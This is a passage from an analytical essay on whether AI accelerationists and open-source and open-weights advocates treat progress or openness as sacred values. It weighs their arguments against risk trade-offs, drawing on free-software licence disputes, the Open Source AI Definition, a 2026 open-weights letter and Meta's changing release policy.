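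3. So if someone slows AI, people will die who would otherwise have lived.
4. Whoever blocks a rescue is responsible for the deaths in the way that a killer is.
5. Therefore slowing AI is a form of murder.

The first premise is plausible, at least for medicine. The second depends on what slows down. Fortune (2023) asked, the day after Andreessen published, whether anyone was seriously calling for a deceleration of AI in science and medicine. The question was fair then, but the answer is less reassuring now. The employees of AI companies who asked in July 2026 for tools to slow development were talking about frontier models, and medical researchers use general-purpose models too. A slowdown at the frontier would probably delay some cures.

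Andreessen leaves the fourth premise unstated. It has some plausibility, since stopping a rescuer is worse than failing to rescue someone yourself. A man who chains up a lifeboat while people drown has done something close to killing them. But a harbour inspector might keep the same boat in port because he thinks its hull is cracked and the crew would drown too. If he is wrong and people die because of his decision, others might call him overcautious or incompetent, but they would not normally call him a murderer.

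As it stands, the argument fails at its third premise, which counts only the deaths caused by withholding AI. Fortune asked about the lives that AI could end. Pixel Envy's *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto'* criticizes Andreessen for not saying the same about deaths caused by a lack of oversight. If withholding a system that would have saved people is murder, it is hard to see why releasing one that kills people is any better.

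Suppose that AI, once developed, would save L lives a year, and that delaying it by one year would lower by p the probability of a catastrophe that kills all 8 billion people. On average, the delay saves more lives than it loses if p × 8 billion is greater than L.

| Lives AI would save each year | Cut in the risk of catastrophe that would justify a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 1 in 80,000 |
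| 1 million | 1 in 8,000 |
| 10 million | 1 in 800 |
| 60 million (roughly everyone who now dies in a year) | 1 in 133 |

So even if AI could abolish death, a year's delay would be worth it if it cut the risk by more than about three-quarters of a percentage point. An accelerationist can reply that delay would not reduce the risk, or would raise it by letting a less careful developer take the lead. If that is true, Andreessen's conclusion follows from his premises about lives, and he needs no sacred value to reach it. But he gives no estimate of the risk, so a reader can't tell whether he judged it tiny or didn't consider it.

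Counting future generations moves the break-even point further towards caution. Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* contends that accelerationists and effective altruists have nearly the same vision of the future. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who shares the hope of a vast population among the stars, calculated in 2003 that humanity would lose an enormous number of potential lives by getting there late. He still concluded that, for a utilitarian, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years, because extinction would lose all of the billions of years the universe has left.

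This reasoning is less persuasive to someone with Verdon's values. If AI systems replaced humans and filled the galaxy, that might be a catastrophe by Bostrom's calculation, but a person who has no preference for cells over chips might consider it a success. The disagreement is then about what is worth saving, so better estimates of risk would not resolve it.

Andreessen's argument counts the many lives that slowing AI could cost but leaves out the lives that AI might endanger. Calling the deaths "murder" doesn't change the count, but it changes how people who want to slow AI look. They generally believe that they are weighing lives against lives, which is a tragic trade-off. When the risk to life from AI is left out, they appear to be giving up lives for the sake of paperwork, which is a taboo trade-off. Readers in the hospital experiment were angrier about taboo trade-offs.

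### Would anything make them slow down?

Neither the founding notes nor the manifesto names a harm that would justify slowing AI. Andreessen concedes only one real drawback, that technology removes some choices from people's lives. He calls this "undoubtedly true" but says the freedom that comes with abundance more than makes up for it. This is ordinary trade-off reasoning, though about a fairly mild problem.

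Verdon told Manifold that the greatest danger is a large gap in AI capabilities, which would let one company or country dominate the rest. His remedy is to spread AI as widely as possible, with open source as a useful if imperfect means. This fear therefore affects his view of who should have AI and gives him another reason to continue developing it. He also said that "you can't even estimate the reward" that people would forgo by stopping AI now. Treating a benefit as too large to estimate is much like treating it as infinite, since no finite risk can outweigh it. Safety campaigners who call extinction infinitely bad have a similar problem, since no finite benefit can outweigh the risk of it.

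The treatment of opponents gives a more mixed picture. According to the culture newsletter Studio Dirt, labels for them by 2023 included "doomers", "decels" and "safetycels", the last for people who put safety first. A writer at 404 Media predicted that someone would call him a "decel" for criticising the manifesto, though he said he was a big fan of technology. Insults on Twitter are weak evidence, and accelerationists receive them too. Reason magazine reports that detractors have called Beff Jezos "unhinged".

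Andreessen's list of enemies is more informative because he wrote it for publication. It includes "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management", along with the Precautionary Principle, which he calls "deeply immoral". Under that principle, people should hold back when an action might do serious harm, even if the evidence is incomplete. He is expressing moral outrage at a whole way of making decisions. But he insists that his enemies are bad ideas and that the people who hold them are captives he would like to free. Tetlock's model predicts contempt and a wish to punish, whereas Andreessen invites these people to join him, though in a condescending way.

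Verdon began his answer to Hsu by joking that he asks worried people whether they have an anxiety disorder. He then argued more seriously against dwelling on catastrophe, saying that people steer the world towards what they expect. On this view, those who study bioweapons may leak one, and those who train a model for hacking may create a dangerous hacker. This is possible and has some historical support, since laboratories have leaked pathogens. But refusing to dwell on catastrophe would be a poor general policy, because it would discourage people from finding problems that already exist and lead them to treat warnings as causes of danger rather than as evidence of it.

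Yet Verdon said in the same interview, given at a Berkeley conference full of people who disagree with him, that he wanted to be challenged and would debate anyone. In April 2026 Andreessen's firm, a16z, published *Who Controls AI Acceleration?* (2026), a debate between Verdon and one of his most prominent optimist critics. People who take offence at the mere suggestion of a trade-off don't usually seek out the people suggesting it.

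Public evidence on the other two questions is thin. Nobody seems to have offered a leading accelerationist compensation for going slower, so we don't know whether an offer would strengthen his commitment. Nor has a serious financial loss tested that commitment. Verdon and Andreessen both have money in AI, so self-interest, which Citation Needed suspected, explains their statements about as well as sincere belief does. Verdon remained an accelerationist after Forbes exposed him, and he may have given up some privacy by doing so, but fame can also help a founder raise money.

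Verdon's remarks on the value of intelligence as such come closest to a sacred value. Andreessen's position looks more like a very confident belief about consequences, which he defends in the language of sin. The best reason to suspect something sacred in both cases is that, in three years of prominent argument, the two men have said so little about when they would want technological progress to stop.

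### Scoring the executives

*Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (Pérez-Urbina, 2025) examines what powerful people in AI have published. The paper uses "Techno-Supremacy Doctrine" for an excessive, often uncritical trust in technology as the best way to solve complicated social problems.

He began with 19 people, mostly heads of AI companies and venture capital firms, and found 32 suitable texts. He kept the seven people who had written most substantially on the subject: Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla, Sundar Pichai, Mustafa Suleyman and Hemant Taneja. He took two texts from each, for a total of 14 from between 2017 and 2025.

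Pérez-Urbina then labelled individual sentences. Some labels mark the doctrine itself, such as a utopian future or technology as the engine of progress. Others mark responses to concerns, such as dismissing a worry, admitting a risk or proposing a solution. Each label counts for or against the doctrine with a weight of 1 or 2, and he converts the totals to rates per 1,000 words. A text's adherence score is its total for the doctrine minus its total against. A balance score, from 0 to 0.5, measures how far the text presents both sides.

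The typical text leaned moderately towards the doctrine, but the spread was wide. Both of Andreessen's texts were extreme and one-sided, while a 2023 speech by Amodei, who runs Anthropic, strongly opposed it. Ten of the 14 texts combined a vision of a utopian future with the idea that technology drives progress. In 13, the author admitted a risk and then offered something that favoured the doctrine, such as a technical fix. The exception was Andreessen's manifesto. Pérez-Urbina says it acknowledges no concerns at all, which is a little too strong given the passage about lost choices.

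Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. Pérez-Urbina links this to commercial competition and to politics after the launch of ChatGPT in late 2022, but cautions that the differences may also reflect a change of audience. With only two texts per author, the pattern could easily be chance. If each author's score were as likely to rise as to fall, five or more of the seven would rise about 23% of the time.

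His scores can't show whether an author holds progress sacred, because the scheme counts trade-off reasoning in the doctrine's favour. If an author argues that a risk is real but that the benefits outweigh it, the scheme labels the sentence "justification" and raises the score. Refuting a concern also raises the score, whether or not the refutation is correct. An author who takes pandemic risks seriously might write 1,000 words that only admit five risks and propose a technical safeguard for each, such as better air filters. The admissions would earn 5 points against the doctrine and the safeguards 10 points for it, so the text would get an adherence score of 5 in the doctrine's favour.

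The paper's only author also reports no second coder to check his labels, and he describes his own work as "anti-TSD", after the doctrine's initials. The paper leaves out tweets and most podcasts, where accelerationists do much of their arguing. It is still useful for showing that these executives disagree widely, and that a text like the manifesto, which admits no serious risk, is unusual even among them.

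### Why progress comforts people

Belief in progress may appeal to people for reasons other than the evidence for it. In *Yes We Can* (2010), Bastiaan Rutjens, Frenk van Harreveld and Joop van der Pligt reported experiments in which participants believed more strongly in human progress after a threat to their sense of control. They proposed that people who can't control their present circumstances find comfort in the promise of more control later.

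Miguel Farias and colleagues reported something similar about science in *Scientific Faith* (2013). Their questionnaire measured belief in science with statements such as that science can solve all the tasks human beings face, which is very close to Andreessen's claim that there is "no material problem" that more technology cannot solve. Among 100 rowers, those about to race scored higher than those at an ordinary training session. In a second experiment, 60 people wrote about either their own death or dental pain, and those who wrote about death scored higher.

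Samples of this size can reliably detect only fairly large effects. For an 80% chance of finding a difference, an experiment with two groups of about 50 needs a true difference of around 0.56 standard deviations, and one with two groups of 30 needs about 0.72. Published effects from small samples also tend to be exaggerated. The rowers who were racing may also have differed from those who were training in ways besides stress.

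The questionnaires measured general attitudes soon after a brief threat. None of the participants was an accelerationist with a settled view about AI policy, and a rower's anxiety before a race is weak evidence of why an engineer spends years promoting e/acc. The findings make it plausible that belief in progress gives some people what religion gives others, which is a reason to examine the belief more closely.

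Verdon explains his opponents' views in much the same way. He thinks they can't live with uncertainty and would rather settle on a future they can control than risk a better one. But the experiments trace optimism about progress to the same need. Psychology of this kind can explain either side's beliefs, so it doesn't favour one over the other.

### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is the best example of an optimist who weighs progress against harm. About six weeks after Andreessen published his manifesto, Buterin replied in an essay called *My Techno-Optimism*. He agreed that technology has made life enormously better and that delaying it usually does a lot of harm. But he thought AI might be different because it could become smarter than people, and he wanted developers to be more selective about what they speed up.

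Buterin called his alternative "d/acc". The "d" stands mainly for defence, but also for decentralisation and democracy. He judges each technology by whether it makes attack or defence easier. Vaccines and air filtration protect people from disease without giving anyone power over them, and encryption protects their private messages in the same way. He would give these much higher priority than autonomous weapons, which mainly help whoever is strongest.

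Buterin's ranking matters because the market won't necessarily favour the same technologies. Suppose a school can spend £20,000 on air filters or on tablets. Filters would also prevent infections among the pupils' families and neighbours, but those people don't pay the school's bills, so it may reasonably buy the tablets. Buterin would subsidise the filters, whereas the founders of e/acc would leave the uses of technology to the market.

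His worry about power is similar to Verdon's. He explained on the 80,000 Hours podcast that if rival AI systems all grow exponentially at the same rate, the ratio between their capabilities stays the same. If their percentage growth rate rises with capability, the ratio increases. For example, suppose that each system grows at a rate equal to the square of its capability, and that one starts at 1.1 and the other at 1. They reach about 9.2 and 5 by time 0.8, and 110 and 10 by time 0.9, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one.

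Vitalik Buterin and Beff Jezos both conclude that AI should be spread widely, but they disagree about speed. a16z crypto's *Vitalik Buterin vs Beff Jezos* describes e/acc as pushing progress forward as quickly as possible, and d/acc as accelerating more carefully to avoid concentrated power and loss of control. Though an optimist, Buterin would accept a slowdown in some circumstances. In a follow-up essay of January 2025, he wrote that if the danger became acute and legal liability proved too weak, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two, to give humanity time to prepare.

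His list also includes cryptographic tools from the field where he made his fortune, so the sceptic's question about commercial interest applies to him too. But a proposal to shut off most of the world's computing power would hurt nearly every technology business, including his own.

Accelerationists have a good reply to the charge that they refuse trade-offs. They count harms that other people ignore. If a regulator approves a dangerous drug, the victims can be identified and their families can sue, but if it delays a good drug for two years, the people who die in the meantime rarely know that anything could have saved them. Officials who fear blame will therefore tend to be too cautious.

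Andreessen's favourite example is nuclear power. In 2013 Pushker Kharecha and the climate scientist James Hansen estimated that nuclear power had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution by replacing fossil fuels. If that is roughly right, countries that abandoned reactors out of caution probably allowed many preventable deaths. People who want to slow AI should have to estimate how many deaths a delay would allow.

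Kharecha and Hansen's comparison is persuasive because they also counted the deaths nuclear power caused, and found far fewer of them than it prevented. Accelerationists who want to persuade anyone outside the movement with their count of deaths from slower AI progress will also need to count the people AI might kill.

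## Open source and open weights as sacred values

The leading accelerationists have said little about what would make them slow down. But free-software programmers wrote down decades ago what they would not compromise on, and they apply those terms whenever they decide whether a licence counts as free.

Richard Stallman's movement calls a program free if its users have four freedoms: to run it for any purpose (freedom 0), to study and change it, to share copies, and to share changed versions. The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source Definition (Annotated)* (2006) also protects the freedom to run a program for any purpose. A licence may not discriminate against any person or group (clause 5) or keep anyone from using the program in a particular field, such as business or genetic research (clause 6).

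In *Analysis of the Open Source Definition* (1999), Bruce Perens, who drafted the definition, ruled out licence terms that exclude particular users, "no matter how laudable their intent". One of his examples was a University of California licence that barred the South African police from using a program for designing electronics, though he thought this a laudable sentiment during apartheid. He also wrote that abortion clinics and anti-abortion organisations must be equally free to use open source software.

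Programmers still hold that true open source places no restrictions on users or use. OpenUK's *Open Source Tools for AI* (2026), written while volunteers were complaining about floods of poor AI-generated code, repeats this rule. A volunteer may reject bad contributions, but the person who sent them can still use the program.

The refusal to restrict use is narrower than it sounds. Stallman notes in *Why programs must not limit the freedom to run them* that a fraudster who uses free software still breaks the law. He adds that programmers need not build functions that lend themselves to uses they dislike. According to the GNU Project's *Free Software Is Even More Important Now*, distributing a program without the four freedoms mistreats its users, but keeping it private wrongs nobody. So a developer who thinks an AI model is too dangerous to release can keep it private without violating freedom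 0 or clause 6. The view that developers ought to publish every model needs a further argument.

### Three attempts to forbid bad uses

Around 2002 the programmer Douglas Crockford published code for JSON, a common format for exchanging data, under a standard permissive licence with one added sentence: "The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil" (SPDX, *JSON License*). The Free Software Foundation, which Stallman founded, objected that the added sentence restricts use and so conflicts with freedom 0 (Meeker 2019, *Good and not Evil*).

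The volunteers who maintain Debian, a version of the Linux operating system, took the sentence seriously. Koch (2010), in *The Software shall be used for Good, not Evil*, wrote that Crockford had replied to him that people who could not tolerate the licence should not use the software. Mouette (2010) judged the licence "definitely non-free". Another volunteer in the discussion said that nobody could tell whether a given use broke the terms. By 2012 somebody had filed bug reports against every Debian package that carried the sentence, according to *RFC on MBF* (2012). A petition called the clause "evil itself", although in *Douglas Crockford* the petitioner mostly complained that it wasted activists' time.

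The sentence was badly drafted, since lawyers can't advise a company on what counts as evil, so all this work over it doesn't necessarily show reverence for a principle. Crockford has told audiences he once gave IBM permission to use one of his programs for evil. He could also be flexible when it helped somebody. In 2006 he released a version of the JSON code under an ordinary open-source licence so that another project could use it, as Bourg (2014) found in *libjson-java contains non free elements from json.org*.

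Coraline Ada Ehmke's Hippocratic License is a harder case, because its purpose was serious. In 2019 programmers protested against a contract between Chef, a software company, and ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency. Chef agreed not to renew the contract, but as It's FOSS explains, a developer whose code is open source cannot stop such an agency from using it. Ehmke wrote her licence to forbid uses that violate human rights. When the Open Source Initiative objected that the licence did not meet its definition of open source, she replied that the fault lay with open source and called the definition "horribly dated", according to Boing Boing (2019).

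In *Sorry, Ms. Ehmke, The “Hippocratic License” Can’t Work*, Perens argued from consequences. He wrote that free software always harms somebody, if only the businesses that compete with it, and that people can live with this because the benefit to everyone is much greater than the harm to a few. He offered to support Ehmke in seeking legal reforms instead. This is trade-off reasoning, which could in principle support the opposite conclusion if the harm were large enough.

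The reaction on the Initiative's mailing list in 2020 was more defensive. Yehuda (2020), in *Thoughts on the subject of ethical licenses*, wrote that members could not tell whether the ethical-source movement was an attack, and that the movement did not share many of their fundamental values. Another participant warned of a "hostile takeover" and had voted against Ehmke's candidacy for the Initiative's board, but thought the two movements agreed on almost everything and should cooperate as separate bodies. Ehmke (2020) thanked people at the Initiative for engaging in good faith and admitted that her side had started out antagonistic.

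The list shows suspicion and a wish to guard a boundary, but little of the contempt that Tetlock's model predicts. Voting against a candidate whose main proposal you oppose is ordinary politics. Ehmke also had a value she would not trade, since she did not want her work to help violate human rights at all. Each side was defending a principle, and neither was offering the other money or convenience.

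Her licence never caught on widely, and The Turing Way's *'Ethical Source'* describes the adoption of such licences as relatively limited. In AI, however, restrictions on use became common. In 2022 BigScience, a research collaboration, released its BLOOM language model under a "responsible AI licence" that banned certain uses and required anyone who redistributed the model to impose the same bans. Meta's licence for its Llama models came with an acceptable use policy and required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask Meta for permission. The Open Source Initiative refused to call Llama open source.

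Developers who build on these models are more relaxed about the rule, which restricts the use of the name "open source" more than it restricts what programmers download. According to VentureBeat, people have made tens of thousands of variations of Llama. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) reports that half of the ten most-used open models carry a licence the Initiative has approved.

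### Why make no exceptions?

Stallman's best practical argument is that restrictions on use would accumulate. Modern programs contain hundreds of components by different authors. If every author could ban the uses he disliked, one might forbid military work, another meat processing and a third any food that isn't kosher. Users would then have to check all the licences before starting any task.

If a program has 300 components, and each has a 1% chance of carrying a ban that covers what you want to do, the chance that none of them does is 0.99^300, or about 5%. Each ban could be reasonable on its own, and the program would still be useless for nearly every purpose. A flat rule against such bans works better here than judging exceptions.

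Other defenders appeal to history. The lawyer Luis Villa once asked the Initiative's mailing list for the best rationale for clause 6, calling his question a provocation. Moen (2017), in *justifying the commercial no-discrimination clause*, answered that withholding commercial use was the oldest way to begin turning shared code into a private product, and pointed to university software of the 1980s. The official annotation to clause 6 gives a similar reason, that the Initiative wanted businesses to join the community. Rosen, in *OSD#5 needs a patch?*, drafted a broader one, that software should not become a battleground for political, philosophical or business wars.

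Stallman also thinks bans wouldn't work. A government that tortures people will ignore a licence that forbids torture, and its courts will dismiss the developer's lawsuit. Perens relied on criminal law to deal with people who misuse software.

These reasons apply unevenly to AI models. A model adapted from two earlier ones has three licences to check, and at the same 1% rate there is a 97% chance that none of them forbids the task. The accumulation argument is therefore much weaker for weights than for ordinary programs. The enforcement argument still holds, because a terrorist would ignore a model's licence too, but it is a reason to doubt licences and doesn't count against a developer who keeps a dangerous model private. Relying on criminal law works when the police can catch offenders afterwards and the damage is limited, and the safety camp doubts that this is true of the most capable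 models. Someone who defended clause 6 only for its results would need a separate argument for weights.

Stallman objects to restrictions on use on principle as well as for their results. He calls them "worse than ineffective" because, he argues, developers should not have such power over users. He compares a program to a pen, which its maker has no right to control even if somebody uses it to write an order for torture. He would presumably keep freedom 0 even if the practical arguments failed, like the librarian who would keep every book whatever the error rates.

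Even strict communities decide in advance which exceptions to their principles they will accept. The GNU General Public License (GPL), the best-known free licence, requires anyone who distributes a modified version to share its source code. This discriminates against people who want to sell closed versions. A Debian volunteer acknowledged this in *Open Software License v2.1* (2004), but said the project did not consider it a relevant form of discrimination. Debian has also made exceptions for convenience. Many computers need closed code from the manufacturer to run parts such as wireless cards, and in 2022 Debian's developers voted to include it in their official installer. They still call that code "non-free", which keeps the principle in their terminology even though they gave up some of it in practice.

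### Ethics, pragmatism and the making of a Debian developer

Stallman and the founders of the Open Source Initiative accept nearly the same licences for different reasons. For Stallman, closed software is an injustice. In another GNU Project essay he argues that any attempt to stop people sharing information, "no matter why", leads to the same harsh methods. In 1998, soon after the browser maker Netscape announced it would publish its source code, the founders of the Initiative wanted to persuade companies. Their annotations to the definition are mostly about efficiency. Clause 3, for example, protects modified versions because software evolves faster when many people can experiment with it.

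Stallman has written that a supporter of open source may be surprised by a closed program that really is better but will admire it, while a free-software activist will turn it down because freedom matters more. The activist refuses to trade freedom for quality or convenience, which are ordinary goods. Stallman allows one exception, which is that people may use a closed program in order to write a free replacement for it. He did this himself in the 1980s, when he used Unix to develop GNU, the free operating system meant to replace it. By the definitions in the experiments, freedom is a sacred value for Stallman, which he will trade only for more freedom.

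The pragmatic wing should be easier to persuade, because anyone who supports openness for its efficiency has to favor something else where openness is inefficient. But people who join for practical reasons can develop moral ones. The anthropologist Gabriella Coleman studied free-software programmers in the San Francisco area and in Debian in the early 2000s. Her book *Coding Freedom* (2013) describes many who began because they enjoyed the work or needed the software, and whose moral commitment grew as they took part.

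Debian deliberately trained its members. Applicants had to have an existing member confirm their identity, answer questions about the project's Social Contract and its guidelines on free licences, and demonstrate technical ability. Coleman sees this process as both moral education and a test of skill. This communal element distinguishes a sacred value from a protected one.

Coleman also found that these programmers avoided taking collective positions on anything except software freedom. Members who disagreed about war or markets could work on the same code because the project took no side. Ehmke was asking the community to take up another cause, which helps explain why her proposal alarmed people who may well have shared her view of ICE.

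Her research is limited as evidence here because she described how programmers came to hold their beliefs and did not ask what harm would make them give up freedom 0. She also finished her fieldwork long before anyone had to decide whether to publish a model that could help with a cyberattack.

### The dispute over training data

In October 2024 the Open Source Initiative published its Open Source AI Definition, which extends the four freedoms to AI systems. The hardest question was what developers must release. Changing an ordinary program requires its source code. The nearest equivalent for a model may be its training data, because without it nobody can rebuild the model or fully check what shaped it.

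The Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires developers to release the weights, the code and enough detail about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. It does not require them to publish the data itself, mainly because developers can't legally or ethically share some data, such as medical records. A stricter rule would have limited open-source AI to the few models whose makers could publish everything.

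Critics inside the movement thought this gave up the freedom to study. Bradley Kuhn of the Software Freedom Conservancy, a charity that supports free-software projects, ran for the Initiative's board in 2025 as an opponent of the definition. The Free Software Foundation said in 2024 that it could not call a machine-learning application free unless its training data was also free. It accepted that a developer might have a valid moral reason to withhold personal medical data. It would still call such a system nonfree, but it thought using one might be excusable for a vital job such as diagnosing disease.

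Weighing patients' privacy against the freedom to study is a tragic trade-off rather than a taboo one, and both sides were willing to make it. They disagreed about where the exception belonged. The Initiative put it in the definition, so a system with some private data can still be called open source, while the Foundation kept its definition strict and excused some uses of systems that don't meet it. The Initiative's definition also lets a company withhold data because it fears copyright lawsuits or wants to keep a commercial secret, as long as it describes the data well enough.

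The Initiative took criticism from the other direction too. Meta, which called Llama open source, disagreed with the new definition and said that no single one existed. Meta had a legal interest in the label, since the European Union's AI Act exempts some open-source models from certain duties. Outsiders tend to consider the definition strict. The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* calls it one of the strictest and wrongly says it requires the data itself to be public.

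The dispute shows a community policing who can use the words "open source", but neither side proposed to stop companies from releasing weights on whatever terms they liked.

### The letter of July 2026

Most of the companies behind the open letter for open weights don't belong to this tradition, although they claim to descend from it. Microsoft's copy of *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) begins with the open-source pioneers of the 1980s. The signatories then argue for open weights on the usual grounds of price, competition and control over data.

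OpenAI, Google and SpaceX signed the letter only after it was published on 24 July. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* observes that the leading closed labs would gain if Washington blocked Chinese makers of open models. By 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories, but neither the Open Source Initiative nor the Free Software Foundation was among them. The Initiative's absence doesn't imply opposition, because its August newsletter linked to the letter as news from Microsoft, one of its sponsors.

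The signatories had financial interests. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open-weight models could increase sales of chips from companies such as Nvidia. Financial interests therefore predict both many of the signatures and Anthropic's refusal to sign about equally well.

The signatories admit that open weights carry "real and distinct risks". Developers lose control of weights once they release them, and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. People who held openness sacred might have declared these risks irrelevant, as some participants in Tetlock's experiment did with the insurance figures. The signatories still argue against prohibition, because defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect.

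The letter argues from the consequences of banning all open weights, which is easy to argue against because it is the most extreme restriction available. The signatories don't discuss the milder option of testing the most capable models before release and holding back those that fail. They warn against "premature restrictions", which implies that some restriction might be timely, and ask for protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" without saying how much harm would be enough. TechRadar calls the letter vague enough to read in several ways. Such vagueness is expected in a text that 270 organisations had to agree on, so the letter is weak evidence of how any one of them would respond to a dangerous model.

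AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* comes closer to giving a threshold. It proposes permitting powerful open models by default and restricting them only when they pose an unacceptable risk that no less burdensome measure can reduce. Regulators would trade off proven risks against the benefits, taking into account how confident they are in their estimates. The proposal's weak point is the demand for proof. Waiting for evidence of faulty brakes leads to a limited number of accidents because the carmaker can recall the cars, but a developer can't recall weights, and the first proof that a model is dangerous might be the damage it does.

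The Open Source Initiative's posts from the same summer mix argument with loyalty. *Openness Made All of This Possible* grants that a "more mindful approach" to developing and releasing AI is sensible. It then makes practical objections to restricting Chinese models, arguing that other countries would keep using them, American researchers would lose the chance to inspect them, and startups would pay more. These claims could turn out false, and someone who relied on them would then have to reconsider. The Initiative wants governments to label and evaluate open models, but it doesn't say what they should do if an evaluation finds a serious danger.

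In *Why Openness Matters More Than Ever*, a newsletter to members, the Initiative's director asks whether governments will treat the commons as a strength to protect or a threat to deter, and promises that the Initiative "will keep fighting" (O'Brien, 2026). The commons can be both, just as a dam or a vaccine laboratory is both valuable and dangerous. But environmental charities write to their supporters in the same way.

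The Cato Institute is less partisan about technology, holding that neither open nor closed models are inherently better and that each suits different tasks. Its firmest commitment is to limited government, so it would presumably object as strongly if officials favoured open models as if they favoured closed ones.

An individual developer, TheAhmadOsman (2026), comes closest to flatly refusing to compromise. In *Opensource AI Must Win*, he warns that a few closed laboratories could create a "subscription economy for cognition". He insists that open AI must remain usable, locally run and community-governed even if today's laboratories disappear, and that access "must not" depend on companies' prices or moderation.

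### Open weights and dissidents

The strongest moral argument for open weights concerns people who live under repressive governments. In *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, Gladstein (2026) describes a hypothetical dissident who plans a protest overnight with the help of an AI model. If she uses ChatGPT or Claude, the company can read her requests, and a government may demand them or a spy may steal them. Running an open model on her own machine keeps her requests private. Closed services also usually require a credit card from a trusted bank, which excludes billions of people.

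Gladstein has spent two years helping activists use AI through the Human Rights Foundation. Activists have built apps for the families of political prisoners and tools for organising protests securely. He says the death of open weights would be a "catastrophe" for human rights, journalism and democracy.

He concedes that models small enough for a phone are not powerful enough to run the assistants activists need, and he calls running a capable model on one's own device an early-stage technology. An activist without an expensive computer therefore has to run a larger model on someone else's machine and trust its owner. Repressive governments can download open weights too, and police who want to sort through a million intercepted messages may gain more from a free model than the activists who wrote them.

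His argument is still good against a total ban but much weaker against withholding a particular model. Suppose the best open model can draft leaflets, translate testimony and write secure software, and a newer one can do the same things slightly better but can also help design a pathogen. If the developer withholds the newer one, the dissident loses only the slight improvement. She would lose a great deal if governments used the danger as an excuse to withhold everything, and people who have dealt with secret police have good reason to expect that.

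Gladstein weighs political liberty, and sometimes lives, against safety. This is a tragic trade-off, and people can refuse it without holding anything sacred in a disreputable sense. The reasoning should be familiar to the safety camp, which also argues that a loss of life or freedom outweighs cheaper software.

The table groups the statements by whether the writer refuses any trade-off, follows a general rule because of its results, or weighs the particular case.

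| Statement | What would justify a limit | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Stallman on freedom 0 | Nothing, if the limit is in a licence; ordinary criminal law may apply | Refusal, with practical reasons that would also support a rule |
| Perens on clause 6 and the Hippocratic License | Nothing in a licence; legal reform instead | Rule |
| July 2026 letter | "Demonstrated" harm, of unstated size | Weighed judgement against a total ban |
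| Open Source Initiative, July 2026 | Not stated | Weighed judgement, with a strong presumption for openness |
| Cato Institute | Not stated | Weighed judgement about models, from a general rule about government |
| AI Frontiers | Unacceptable risk that no cheaper measure can reduce | Weighed judgement |
| TheAhmadOsman | Not stated | Closest to a refusal |
| Gladstein | Not stated | Weighed judgement between two serious values |

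Advocates most commonly state no threshold. They may not have one, or they may think that naming one would help opponents who are already asking for too much.

### What Meta's reversals show

Meta is a rare case in which a declared commitment to openness can be tested against changing costs. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which argued that open models would be good for developers, good for the world and safer than the alternatives. He also explained why they suited Meta. The company did not make its money by selling access to models, so giving them away cost it little, and he wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's platform as Meta had depended on Apple's.

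A year later, in a note on "personal superintelligence", Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it open sourced. In April 2026 Meta introduced Muse Spark, a closed model, as the successor to the Llama line. Meta signed the letter for open weights in July. In August it released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model, while Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models.

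Meta treated the decision to close its leading model as a matter of product strategy. If the company had held openness sacred, it would have had to explain the decision as a betrayal. Its openness therefore looks like a strong preference or a commercial interest, as Zuckerberg's 2024 account suggested.

The reversals don't show whether he changed course out of fear or for money. In the spring of 2024 he told an interviewer that Meta would stop releasing models if their capabilities changed in a way that made release irresponsible, so his later caution fits that statement. But a company would keep its most capable model closed and release a lesser one whether it worried about risk or wanted to charge for its best work. It would be more telling if Meta closed a model it had no prospect of selling, or published one that would have earned it a great deal.

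The lesson from Meta does not apply to volunteer developers. Zuckerberg answers to shareholders and can reverse a policy quickly. Debian's members agreed to a written contract, taught it to newcomers, and spent years arguing over a sentence in the JSON licence that most companies' customers never noticed, though nobody was paying them to care about that licence. They would probably see Meta's reversals as proof that they were right not to call Llama "open source".

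Volunteers' work on open source is not purely a sacrifice either. Tan and Vincent (2025) argue that open source only looks like a spontaneous gift economy, because employers, sponsors and public subsidies support much of the work. They add that this arrangement is breaking down for the largest AI models, which cost too much to train. Hardly any volunteer has therefore faced Zuckerberg's decision. A programmer who insists on releasing everything may be sincere without ever having owned anything dangerous to release, so we can't tell from Debian's record or Meta's what such a person would do if they had.

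### Whose freedom?

Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people who favor openness. Kelkar (2026), in *The open-weight AI movement can learn a lot from the history*, argues that open source failed at its original political goal. Stallman wanted to free computer users, but the movement mainly freed developers. Kelkar argues that sharing source code could serve many goals, and that those goals changed as the world did, so he doesn't call the outcome a betrayal. He warns that advocates of open weights also agree on a means but haven't decided whom they want to free.

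Ordinary experience supports him. Linux runs much of the internet, but someone who shops or banks on a site that uses it has no more control over the site than if the software were closed. She does benefit indirectly, through lower costs and code that more experts have checked, but that is different from the freedom Stallman promised.

Gladstein's activists may be a partial answer, since some of them have made working software by describing what they wanted to an AI agent. If that becomes common, people who can't program could use the freedom to modify for the first time, but they would still rely on a company to train the model. OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) argues that a community which depends on a gift the giver can revoke has "a tenancy" and not a commons. The GPL prevents anyone from closing free code again, and the essay points out that weights have no equivalent.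 The tenancy claim is slightly overstated, because a company can't take back files that people have already downloaded. But it can decline to publish the next version, as Meta did with Muse Spark, and an old model soon loses much of its value.

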